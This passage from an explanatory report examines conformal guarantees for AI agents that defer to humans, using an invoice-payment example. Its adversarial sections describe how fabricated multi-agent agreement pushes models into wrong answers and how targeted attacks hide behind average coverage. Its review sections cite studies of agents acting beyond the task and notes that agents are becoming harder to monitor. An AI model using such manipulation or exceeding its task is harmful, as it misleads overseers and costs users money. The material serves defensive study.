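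The rule the paper uses sets the bet b to the average gain so far divided by (1 − α)². With a 5% budget and no failures, b is about a tenth of the largest allowed bet, and certification takes roughly 1,800 correct outputs. In the paper's simulation with a 30% budget, the rule did about as well as the best fixed bet, so it is weak mainly at small budgets, which are the ones a payment agent needs.

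### How long any such test must take

Khosravi and Huo also prove a lower bound on the average number of outputs that any sequential test needs. Suppose the test must pass a safe threshold at least 95% of the time and an unsafe one at most 5% of the time. With a 5% failure budget, it needs at least about 330 outputs on average if the true failure rate is 2.5%, and at least about 2,350 if the rate is 4%, because a rate closer to the budget is harder to distinguish from an unsafe one.

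They call their method rate-optimal because its upper bound on the number of outputs needed grows at the same rate as the minimum when the margin shrinks. For one threshold with a true rate of 2.5%, however, the upper bound is about 25,600 outputs, nearly 80 times the minimum. They conclude that only a better score can speed up certification, but a better betting rule would also help when the budget is small.

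### What the certificate assumes

The method doesn't need exchangeability, and the company may retrain the model between rounds as long as it finalizes the model and the score before seeing the next outcome. The method has two other requirements.

Risk must rise with the score, so that if a loose threshold is safe, every stricter one is too. A safe threshold must also stay safe, or get worse only slowly. In the basic version, certificates are permanent. If the loosest threshold passes on spring invoices, the agent keeps using that threshold after the foreign branch opens in July. A second version cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart uses up 100 to 400 rounds. The company has to schedule restarts close enough together that little can change between them.

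Even with a safe threshold, the observed failure rate can exceed the budget by chance. The theorem therefore allows an overshoot that shrinks as the agent releases more outputs. Based on the constants in the proof, the overshoot allowed at 95% confidence is about 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 released outputs and 0.7 after 100,000. If a hospital's contract allows a 5% failure rate, the limit after 1,000 released outputs is therefore about 11.5%.

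### Checking the outputs nobody used

The automatic check has to run on every output, including those the agent withheld, because testing a looser threshold requires check results for outputs that the current threshold withholds. If the check runs only on released outputs, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold can never loosen. An agent that starts by deferring on everything would have no released outputs to check, so it would keep deferring on everything.

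A program can check additional maths answers or dosage rules with little extra effort. The invoice company has no such program, because someone has to look into a payment to find out whether it is right. The clerk already does this for the deferred invoices, but nobody checks the payments that the agent made alone.

Khosravi and Huo offer a version for expensive checks, which checks a random sample of all outputs and weights the results as Kiyani and colleagues do. Khosravi and Huo tested it on maths problems with a 40% budget, in 20 runs of 2,000 rounds each.

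| Share of outputs checked | Rounds until the first certificate | Action rate | Final failure rate | Runs that crossed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

The delay grows about as the theory predicts. The last column is less reassuring, because more runs crossed the limit at some point even though the average failure rate fell. It isn't clear whether this contradicts the theorem, because the paper sometimes defines a crossing as exceeding the budget and sometimes as exceeding the budget plus the allowed overshoot. Also, 6 of 20 runs crossing could be bad luck even if the true chance were 20%.

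### What the tests found

In the main experiment, small specialist models answered questions from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and maths, under six budgets. The proposed method stayed within budget in all 480 runs. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within budget, but it released no answers in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and budget. A method that gives recent cases more weight exceeded the budget in 142 runs.

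Conformal Selective Acting released between 29% and 72% of answers at the budgets highlighted in the paper, mostly 20%. With a 5% budget, it released nothing on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a set of school maths problems on which the model failed only 5% of the time anyway.

The number of runs overstates the evidence because each run repeats the same 565 to 2,880 questions 30 times in shuffled order. This gives the tests far more rounds to reach a certificate than the original questions would. The count of violations also excludes the first 500 releases, when an early cluster of failures would cause harm.

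Khosravi and Huo then ran five tests in which they retrained the model between batches of questions, using four different models and 10,300 rounds in all. Again they report no violations in 100 runs, with at least half the answers released. The budgets were between 15% and 40%, and in one case the model would have met the budget on average without a guard. On the maths test, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in at least one run, against a budget of 40%. They don't count this as a violation because the allowed overshoot covers it. They also shuffled the recorded answers for the runs, which mixes early and late versions of the model and removes much of the change over time that retraining would cause.

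A third experiment presented questions in adversarial orders, such as easy ones first and hard ones later. The method stayed within budget in all 16 set-ups, but in 9 of them it did so by releasing nothing.

### The two methods compared

| | Strategic Decision Support (Kiyani and colleagues) | Conformal Selective Acting (Khosravi and Huo) |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must check | Whether help changed the result, for deferred cases and spot checks | Whether the output was right, for all outputs or a random sample |
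| What it limits | Missed-deferral rate | Selective risk |
| When the limit holds | At a time fixed in advance | At every moment |
| What it assumes about the cases | Nothing | Risk rises with the score, and safe thresholds stay nearly safe |
| How it starts | Acts alone at once, with no useful limit | Defers on everything until a threshold passes |
| Addition to the target, main term, 95% confidence | 84 points after 1,000 cases where asking would have helped, 8 after 100,000 | 6.5 points after 1,000 released outputs, 0.7 after 100,000 |

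The units in the last row differ, which widens the gap further. The invoice agent pays 800 invoices a month without asking a human, so once it has a certified threshold it reaches 1,000 released payments in about five weeks, compared with 25 months for 1,000 useful requests. However, a low selective risk doesn't rule out a high missed-deferral rate, as the monthly example showed.

For payments, I expect the slow start of Conformal Selective Acting to be safer, because an agent that acts alone from the first day learns from its mistakes only after they have cost money.

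### How many spot checks to buy

Both methods become more useful with more checks, and somebody has to do them. Deng works this out for fraud departments, where the truth about a payment may arrive months later through a customer's complaint. A random sample of payments goes to an analyst, and the system may act alone on a group of cases only if

upper limit from the audits + assumed drift per month × average age of the audits ≤ error budget.

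The drift term is the assumption that the two-worlds proof shows is unavoidable. Deng has the company declare it before looking at the results.

Suppose the invoice company has a 1% budget, assumes that the error rate can rise by 0.1 points a month, and waits two months for each audit result. If it collects audits over eight months, their average age is six months, including the wait. Drift then uses up 0.6 points of the budget, so the audits must show a rate below 0.4%. At 95% confidence, this takes about 750 audits with no errors, or 94 a month, which is 12% of the payments the agent makes alone. The company can't audit fewer each month by collecting for longer, because the extra drift would increase the number of audits it needs faster than the extra months would supply them. If the assumed drift is 0.2 points a month, the company has to audit about 42% of these payments.

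Deng tested the approach on three sets of financial records, with simulated audits and no allowance for drift. The system could act alone on 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, but with audits included, people still had to review 24%, 46% and 43%. On the third set, audits made up more than half of the human reviews.

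## Does the guarantee hold against an adversary?

Deng's allowance for drift assumes that the error rate rises slowly, but a fraudster who discovers that the agent pays a certain kind of invoice without asking can send fifty more the next day.

New branches and tax rules change the invoices for reasons unrelated to the agent's threshold, but a fraudster writes invoices to score below it. This breaks exchangeability, and the counting argument behind conformal risk control fails because a successful attack is almost certain to be among the lowest-scoring harmful invoices.

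An attacker may have up to three powers:

- **Altering the input.** The fraudster changes the invoice itself, such as its wording or layout.
- **Altering the context.** The invoice stays the same, but the fraudster changes something else that the model reads before it produces a score, such as an email or a message from another agent. The attacks on tool-call fields described earlier used this power.
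- **Choosing the cases.** The fraudster decides which invoices to attack, and so where the errors fall.

A defence against one of these can fail against another.

### A defence that pools several models

When several AI models discuss a question, they may talk one another into a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* offers a defence called Conformal Social Choice. Three models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) each give a probability for every possible answer. In three further rounds, each model reads a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities and may revise its own. The system then averages the three sets of probabilities and applies split conformal prediction to the averages, which produces a set of answers. The system acts alone only if this set contains exactly one answer, and an empty set leads to a full manual review.

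The main test used 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, most of which have ten possible answers. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on almost a quarter of those they later agreed on a wrong answer. Including questions they agreed on from the start, they agreed on a wrong answer 586 times. With an error budget of 5%, the system would have deferred in 81.9% of these cases because the prediction set contained more than one answer.

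It would also have deferred on 31.9% of the 3,434 questions where the models agreed on the right answer. Among the agreements it didn't flag, at most about 4% were wrong, compared with 15% of all agreements.

Ordinary thresholds did nearly as well as the conformal step. A rule that defers whenever the leading answer's average probability is below 95% flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. Most of the protection therefore comes from the pooled probabilities. The conformal step adds the coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the human.

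The results also varied by subject. In maths, the method flagged only 4 of 35 wrong agreements. Those 35 made up about 5% of the maths questions, roughly what the error budget allowed, so little deferral was needed to stay near the budget. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the right ones.

The guarantee applies to the prediction sets produced after a round that the company fixes in advance. It doesn't cover a system that stops the debate as soon as one answer remains, because such a system gets several chances to stop on a wrong answer. The guarantee also assumes that the models influence one another in use as they did during calibration.

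### Fabricated agreement

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated on four small open-weight models that answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then showed each model the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. An attacker needs only control over the messages a model reads, not access to its weights or calibration data.

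Fabricated messages lowered coverage from 90% to 74%. They removed the right answer from the prediction set for 19.8% of the questions and added it for 3.2%. When the fabricated models disagreed with one another, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

Hu and Su also rebuilt the pooled deferral rule from Conformal Social Choice with their four models. They separately examined the tenth of questions on which an attacker could do the most damage, where confidence in the right answer was just high enough for the set to include it. The table shows results for the pool and for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, which was not in the pool.

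| | Models answer alone | After fabricated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pool: coverage | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| Pool: coverage on the targeted tenth | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Pool: action rate | 44.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B: coverage | about 90% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B: coverage on the targeted tenth | 87.2% | 30.3% |

Pooling gave little protection because all four models read the same fabricated conversation, so their probabilities moved in the same direction.

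A company promised 90% coverage would probably notice an overall figure of 76%, though Hu and Su describe that figure as reassuring to a company that monitors only the average. Their other test shows more clearly how an average can hide a targeted attack. An attacker who chose 10% of the questions lowered coverage on those from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. The attacker didn't need to know the right answers. Hiding the model's scores would help little, because attackers who couldn't see them still lowered coverage on their chosen questions by 36 to 38 points.

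For a deferral rule, the main danger is that the system acts on the planted answer. Hu and Su measured how often this happened on questions where the fabricated agreement changed the leading answer from right to wrong. The pool acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of these cases, or about 8 of the 64 in a typical data split. For single models, the rate ranged from 0.2% for Gemma-2-9B to 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

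They conclude that neither scale nor confidence protects a model. They tested only one large model, which is weak evidence about scale, especially since the small Qwen model also had the highest rate of the four small ones. All the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment also tests the deferral rule rather than the original system, which calibrates on answers that the models give after a real debate. That system's threshold therefore already allows for some wrong agreement, but not for an attacker who can produce it at will.

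Models tended to be more vulnerable when the messages caused a larger drop in the probability they gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were about equally confident when they answered alone, but under pressure that probability fell by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. A company can run a similar test before deployment by counting how often fabricated agreement changes a model's answer. In two sets of tests with six models each, the models that changed their answers more often tended to have lower coverage under attack, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71.

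### Why reweighting fails, and what worked

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for changes in how common each kind of case is. Here the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change.

Reweighting would not help even if the company treated the conversation as part of the input, because the calibration cases contain no such conversations to weight. Even if they did, an attacker could change the conversation after the company had estimated the weights. Hu and Su therefore call this a worst-case problem rather than a reweighting problem.

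Giving each model its own threshold didn't solve the problem either. Gemma kept its 90% coverage under attack, but the other three models fell to between 61% and 74%. Using one threshold for all four models had made Llama-3.1-8B appear immune, with 99.3% coverage under attack, but with its own threshold its coverage was 72%.

When Hu and Su calibrated on answers that the models gave under the same fabricated agreement, coverage recovered to 90.0% overall and 83.9% on the targeted tenth. This lowered the minimum probability for keeping an answer from 10.3% to 0.9%, so the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The pool then acted alone on only 3.6% of the attacked questions. Hu and Su compare this with 44.6% without an attack, but the attack itself caused most of the drop, since the rate under attack was already down to 9.2% with the old threshold.

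The company can use this repair selectively only if it knows which cases are under attack, and then it could defer on those cases or delete the messages instead. Otherwise, it has to apply the cautious threshold to every case, including those that nobody attacked.

A smaller error budget involves a similar tradeoff. Cutting the budget from 10% to 5% reduced the share of changed cases in which the pool acted on the planted answer from 12.1% to 1.9%, but it also reduced the pool's action rate under attack from 9.2% to 2.6%.

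Hu and Su advise companies not to let a system act on a single remaining answer when other agents' messages can influence it. A less drastic option is to keep those messages away from the model that computes the score, much as CORA's Goal-Lock keeps the user's request fixed.

### When the attacker can make only small changes

If the attacker alters the input itself, a company can still get a guarantee by assuming a limit on the size of the change. Gendler, Weng and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). Changes too faint for a person to notice lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 90% to between 27% and 38% on three image datasets.

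Their method makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the scores. Two nearly identical images have nearly the same range of noisy copies, so a small change to the image can't change the average much. After a suitable rescaling, the score rises by at most δ/σ, where δ is the largest change the attacker can make and σ is the strength of the noise. The method raises the threshold by the same amount:

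robust threshold = ordinary threshold + δ/σ.

With probability at least 1 − α, the right answer for the original image scores at or below the ordinary threshold. The attack adds at most δ/σ to that score, so the right answer still scores at or below the robust threshold. This holds for every attack within the limit, known or not.

But a higher threshold lets more answers into the set. Suppose the ordinary threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.80, and the noise is twice as strong as the largest attack. The robust threshold then corresponds to 0.91, so an answer needs an average probability of only 9% to stay in the set, instead of 20%. More sets then contain several answers, so the agent defers more often.

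*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) shows a gap in this guarantee. The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but a program can only average a limited number of noisy copies, such as 256. The paper corrects for the estimation error by adding an allowance twice, once for the original image and once for the altered one. With 256 copies and 99.9% confidence, each allowance is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example above, the two allowances push the threshold above 1, so every possible answer stays in the set.

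The repaired method had the same problem in experiments by Yan and colleagues, where its sets contained every label. They then changed the scores and the training, which made the sets up to 4.4, 5.5 and 16.9 times smaller on the three image collections. The sets still contained about 2 of 10 labels, 18 of 100 and 59 of 1,000. An agent that acts only when one answer remains would rarely act with sets of 18 or 59 labels.

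*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) gets smaller prediction sets by covering most of the possible changes to an input instead of all of them. This works better against random disturbances than against attackers, who can pick one of the changes left out.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid estimating the average. They add noise once to each image, run ordinary conformal prediction, and calculate how far an attack could lower its coverage. If coverage without an attack is c, coverage under attack is at least

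Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ),

where r is the largest change the attacker can make, σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To keep 90% coverage when the largest attack is half as strong as the noise, the company has to calibrate for 96.3%. The resulting sets were about as small as those of an earlier method that needed at least 70 noisy copies of each image.

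A small error budget is also harder to meet under attack. By the formula, to keep errors to 1% under an attack half as strong as the noise, the company must keep them to about 0.24% when there is no attack. Because of the 1/(n + 1) floor, it then needs 424 checked cases instead of 99, or about 2,270 if the attack can be as strong as the noise.

This guarantee holds on average over both the cases and the noise, so the program must draw new noise each time, and the attacker must not know it in advance.

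### Text has no natural limit

Limiting the size of a change makes sense for photographs, because a change too faint to see doesn't alter what the picture shows. Text has no comparable measure, since changing one digit can send a payment to a different account, while rewriting a whole cover letter may not matter. Changes to tool output are even harder to limit, because an attacker who controls a web page or a supplier's database can replace everything the agent reads from it.

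Researchers often count edits instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studies a program that sorts news articles into four topics while an attacker inserts tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A check then approves the program's answer or abstains. An existing check approves an answer only if it can show that no permitted insertion would change it, but it must run the model many times for each article. The paper proposes a check that adds only one run. It is calibrated with conformal risk control so that, on average, it approves an answer the attacker has changed in at most 5% of cases.

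The table shows the share of articles that each check approved.

| Tokens the attacker may insert | Costly check | Cheaper check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

Most sentences have more than five tokens, and an email to an invoice agent may contain hundreds that the sender chose. A check of this kind would make the agent defer on almost everything. Classifying news by topic is also a favourable case, because a few extra words rarely change what an article is about.

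Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that errors can exceed the budget for some kinds of case. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control which cases arrive, but fraudsters choose which invoices to send.

Some methods limit how far the whole distribution of cases may shift, rather than how much each case may change. They have a similar drawback. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the prediction sets grew steeply as one measure of the allowed shift increased, approaching sets that contained every class.

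### Scores that the attacker can't reach

If the company can't reasonably assume a limit on the size of an attacker's change, it can base the score only on information that the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses this approach to detect attacks on computer networks. An attack that doesn't change the score doesn't affect coverage, so the guarantee can be exact however large the attack is. The guarantee depends on the method correctly identifying from data which features an attacker can't influence.

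An invoice agent could base its score on whether the account number matches one the clerk has confirmed with the supplier by phone. The wording of an invoice can't change that record. But a score limited to such facts leaves out much of the evidence, and a new supplier has no confirmed account, so the agent would have to defer more often.

The agent itself can also cause a misleading score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

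### A hundred errors of the attacker's choosing

The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès and the spot-check method of Kiyani and colleagues do not assume exchangeability or anything else about how cases arise, so their limits can hold even when a fraudster writes some of the invoices. However, these limits apply only to the long-run average.

An error rate of 1% over 10,000 actions allows 100 errors, and the guarantee doesn't restrict where they fall. Suppose the agent may pay up to $10,000 without asking, and the average invoice is $500. A hundred errors spread at random would cost about $50,000. If an attacker concentrates them on the largest payments the agent can make alone, they would cost $1 million. A company that tracks only the error rate would see 1% in both cases. The errors could also all fall on one supplier or within a single afternoon.

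Measuring losses in dollars makes the limit reflect the size of each payment, but conformal risk control still assumes that new invoices are exchangeable with the old ones. One version of the tool-call method calibrates only on attacked cases, which works only if future attacks resemble those in the calibration set.

Fixed caps don't depend on this. For example, the company could require the clerk's approval for any payment that would bring the day's total to accounts the agent has never paid before above $20,000. A fraudster using new accounts could then defeat the score completely and still take no more than $20,000 a day without the clerk's approval.

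## What if the human is wrong, slow or overloaded?

A daily cap stops the fraudster only if the clerk refuses the bad payments above it. Most guarantees of task success assume that the human decides correctly. KnowNo's proof, for example, requires a human who always picks the right action from the set.

### Adding the human's errors to the budget

A decision fails if the agent acts alone and gets it wrong, or if the agent defers and the human gets it wrong. Both can't happen on the same decision, so the two rates add up:

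total failure rate ≤ α + d × h.

Here α limits the wrong actions the agent takes alone, as a share of all cases, d is the share of cases it defers, and h is the human's error rate on those cases. If α is 5%, d is 40% and h is 10%, the limit on the overall error rate is 5% + 4% = 9%, almost twice α. If α limits the selective risk instead, it applies only to the 60% of cases the agent handles alone, and the overall limit is 3% + 4% = 7%.

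A smaller budget can make this worse. Suppose the company cuts α to 2%, which raises the deferral rate to 80%, and the clerk also gets 10% of the additional cases wrong. The limit then rises from 9% to 10%.

On a long task, the human's error rate h can add to the risk of failure at each request. An agent that defers on 5% of the steps in a 50-step task makes 2.5 requests on average, so a human who gets 10% of requests wrong can add up to 25 percentage points to the task's failure rate.

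### Deferred cases are harder than average

The company may know its clerk's overall accuracy, but h is the clerk's error rate on the cases the agent found doubtful. Suppose the clerk gets 10% of the deferred invoices wrong and would get 1% of the others wrong. The clerk's average error rate over all invoices would be 4.6%, and using it in the formula would give a limit of 6.8% instead of 9%.

In a trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), some participants classified pictures and sentences without help. They made more mistakes on the cases for which a model had produced larger prediction sets, so the same cases tended to be hard for both people and the model.

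Even a careless clerk can have a low error rate on deferred invoices. In the monthly example, 32 of the 200 deferred invoices are bad. A clerk who approves all 200 without looking is wrong on only 16% of them, yet the company pays all 40 of the month's bad invoices. The company should measure what share of the bad invoices the clerk catches, for example by adding some that it already knows are bad.

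### How often reviewers miss the problem

Three experiments measured this in people who supervise agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command.

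The last column applies each miss rate to the clerk, who sees 32 of the month's 40 bad invoices.

| Study | What reviewers should have stopped | Share they missed | Bad invoices paid at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | 86.4% | 36 of 40 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 60.6% | 27 of 40 |
| Yan, people who approved every action | Actions beyond the task | 40.3% | 21 of 40 |

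A clerk might do much better than the people in these tests. Anthropic published its figures to support a product decision, and its testers weren't working on their own code. Some of the extra actions in Yan's study were fairly innocent. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post that the user was travelling.

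Good screening didn't make up for weak review. In another of Yan's groups, a model let 8 actions through and asked people about the other 10. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went beyond the task, so the model had no missed deferrals by the measure used for deferral rules. People still approved those 7 actions 46.1% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but 81% of the rules were "ask", and people approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task that they were then asked about.

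Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Its automatic classifier, auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had approved 800 of those 937. If the classifier had asked these testers instead of blocking, it would have stopped only 137 commands, although people may check a request more carefully when they know a classifier has flagged it. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

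### Approving by habit

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are routine, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, possibly because plans contain more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in production show only a raw command on a single line.

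Many users stop reviewing requests. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

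Reviewers' confidence does little to help spot this. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. A visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a company would have to often include known bad invoices to keep a clerk alert.

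Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites containing manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent, partly because they ended tasks whenever the agent did something unexpected. They also watched the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page.

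Habitual approval also damages later calibration. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and concluded that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Suppose the company recalibrates using the clerk's approvals as the right answers, and the clerk misses 40% of bad invoices whatever their score. The records then contain only 60% of the real harm, so a 1% limit on recorded harm allows a true rate of almost 1.7%. Kiyani and colleagues' missed-deferral rate leaves out bad payments that the clerk would also approve, so it falls to zero if the clerk approves everything.

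### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and defers on 15% of them, it sends 1,500 cases a day to human reviewers. At two minutes per case, that is 50 hours of work. If one person can do six hours of careful review a day, the company needs nine reviewers. Four reviewers would have 24 hours between them, enough for 720 of the 1,500 cases.

The company might raise the threshold until only 720 cases a day exceed it. The agent then acts alone on another 780 cases that the calibrated rule would have deferred. If 5% of those are harmful, the change adds 39 harmful actions a day, or 0.39 percentage points. The original guarantee no longer applies, but the company can calculate a new one. If it chooses the threshold only to fit the workload, without looking at which calibration cases were harmful, it has a single candidate threshold and can use the binomial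 formula directly. The result is the error rate it can guarantee with its current staff, which may be well above the one it wanted.

If the company keeps the threshold and tells the reviewers to hurry, they have 58 seconds for each case. The limit on the agent's own errors still holds, but h is likely to rise, and so is the total failure rate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into the repair.

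If the reviewers keep to two minutes, the queue grows by 780 cases a day. Nothing harmful happens without approval, but suppliers wait for their money. The company can't simply add the cost of delay to the loss in conformal risk control, because that cost rises as the rule becomes more cautious, which the basic method doesn't allow.

The clerk is also likely to be overloaded when the invoices are unfamiliar. If the company opens a foreign branch, the agent defers more often because foreign invoices are new to it, and they are new to the clerk too.

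### Does a prediction set help the human decide?

Cresswell and colleagues ran their randomised trial to test whether people decide better with a prediction set as a shortlist. The main part had 450 participants, with 50 in each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Each participant saw either no suggestions, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set that varied in size but had about the same coverage as the three answers.

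The table gives the gains as Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against three answers | Accuracy of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions in online comments | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
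| Types of named things in sentences | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

Conformal sets clearly improved people's accuracy but didn't consistently make them faster. On the second and third tasks, people with the sets were still less accurate than the model alone. On emotions, they got 59.1% right, compared with the model's 67.2%.

The gains also overstate what a deferral rule would achieve. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but the agent would have handled those cases itself. The human would see only the sets with several answers, where the benefit was smaller.

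People may choose more accurately when they aren't free to reject the shortlist. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers sorting distorted pictures into 16 categories. Alone, people got 76.0% right and the classifier got 84.8%. At every competitive setting of α, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the shortlist than when they could also pick an answer outside it. Most shortlists contain the right answer, and people were apparently not good at telling which ones didn't.

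That result may not carry over to payments. If the set contains only "pay in full" and "deduct the credit note", a clerk who must choose from it can't report a fraud. Forcing the choice can therefore turn a right judgement into a wrong one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses conformal risk control to keep the rate of such reversals below a level the user chooses. It found a tradeoff between this harm and average accuracy in data from two studies with real people.

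*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), by Hullman and colleagues, warns against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level or algorithm from a single experiment. It also argues that research on conformal prediction prioritizes coverage over properties that may matter more to people, such as low losses from the final decision.

### Methods that take the human into account

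Learning to defer requires training on records of the human's answers as well as the correct answers. In their history of the field, Bary and colleagues credit Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a consistent training objective, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, training leads to the best division of work between model and human. Consistency doesn't limit the error rate after any particular number of cases. The deferral rule also usually has to be retrained when the staff changes.

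Bary and colleagues' own method avoids this training. It picks the expert who is best at telling apart the answers in the set, rating each expert only on past cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer were in that set. On images of skin lesions, the version with the best model got 90.8% right, compared with 83.9% for the model alone and 80.6% for the best expert. It needed 840 labelled cases per expert, while the trained methods used 8,000. However, the experts were simulated, and the method deferred on 32% of cases. The best trained method deferred on only 7% and was almost as accurate, at 90.2%, partly because its training had also improved the model.

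The coverage guarantee doesn't limit the chosen expert's errors. The method for selecting an expert can also overestimate their accuracy. Suppose that on 100 past duplicates and part-deliveries, a clerk was right 49 times, confused the two once, and wrongly reported fraud 50 times. When the set contains only "duplicate" and "part-delivery", the method ignores the fraud reports and rates the clerk at 98%, based on the other 50 cases. It also sends every case of a given kind to the same person, who may become overloaded. Bary and colleagues cite other methods that limit workload.

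In Noorani and colleagues' method for multi-round dialogues, the user sets two requirements for the AI system's prediction sets. One limits how often the system leaves out a right answer that the human already had, and the other limits how often it fails to supply one that the human lacked. The user also decides what "had" means, for example that the human proposed the answer in the current round, or at any point in the dialogue. The system adjusts a separate threshold for each requirement after it learns the right answer to a case.

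Each error rate, measured as a share of all cases, exceeds its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT) after T cases, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, this limit is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1 point after 10,000. It holds however the human behaves, even if they get tired or change strategy.

The coverage guarantee applies to the system's sets, not to the human's final answer. Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 50 people who had to estimate the number of shapes in a picture after looking at it for one second. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the system's set, looked at the picture again and revised the range. In one version of the system, people who started with the right number in their range dropped it in 5.1% of cases normally, and in 35.3% when the system had wrongly left it out. In another version, people who started without the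 right number added it in 6.4% of cases when the system left it out and in 35.8% when the system included it. These people therefore still missed the right number almost two times in three when the system's set included it, so a company that used the method would still have to measure h.

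## What have hospitals and medical studies found?

Hospitals record what happens to each patient, so they can measure how well a system and the people overseeing it do together. Checking a coverage guarantee doesn't measure this, because a system can stay within its error budget without helping anyone, and it can help patients even if its guarantee fails. The evidence closest to real care comes from COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system. Studies of prostate biopsies, cervical smears, lung cancer and intensive care run the methods on stored samples and old records, so the results can't change the treatment of those patients.

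### A sepsis warning that can withhold judgement

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Treatment works better when it starts early, but the first signs are easy to miss. COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from their record, including blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results.

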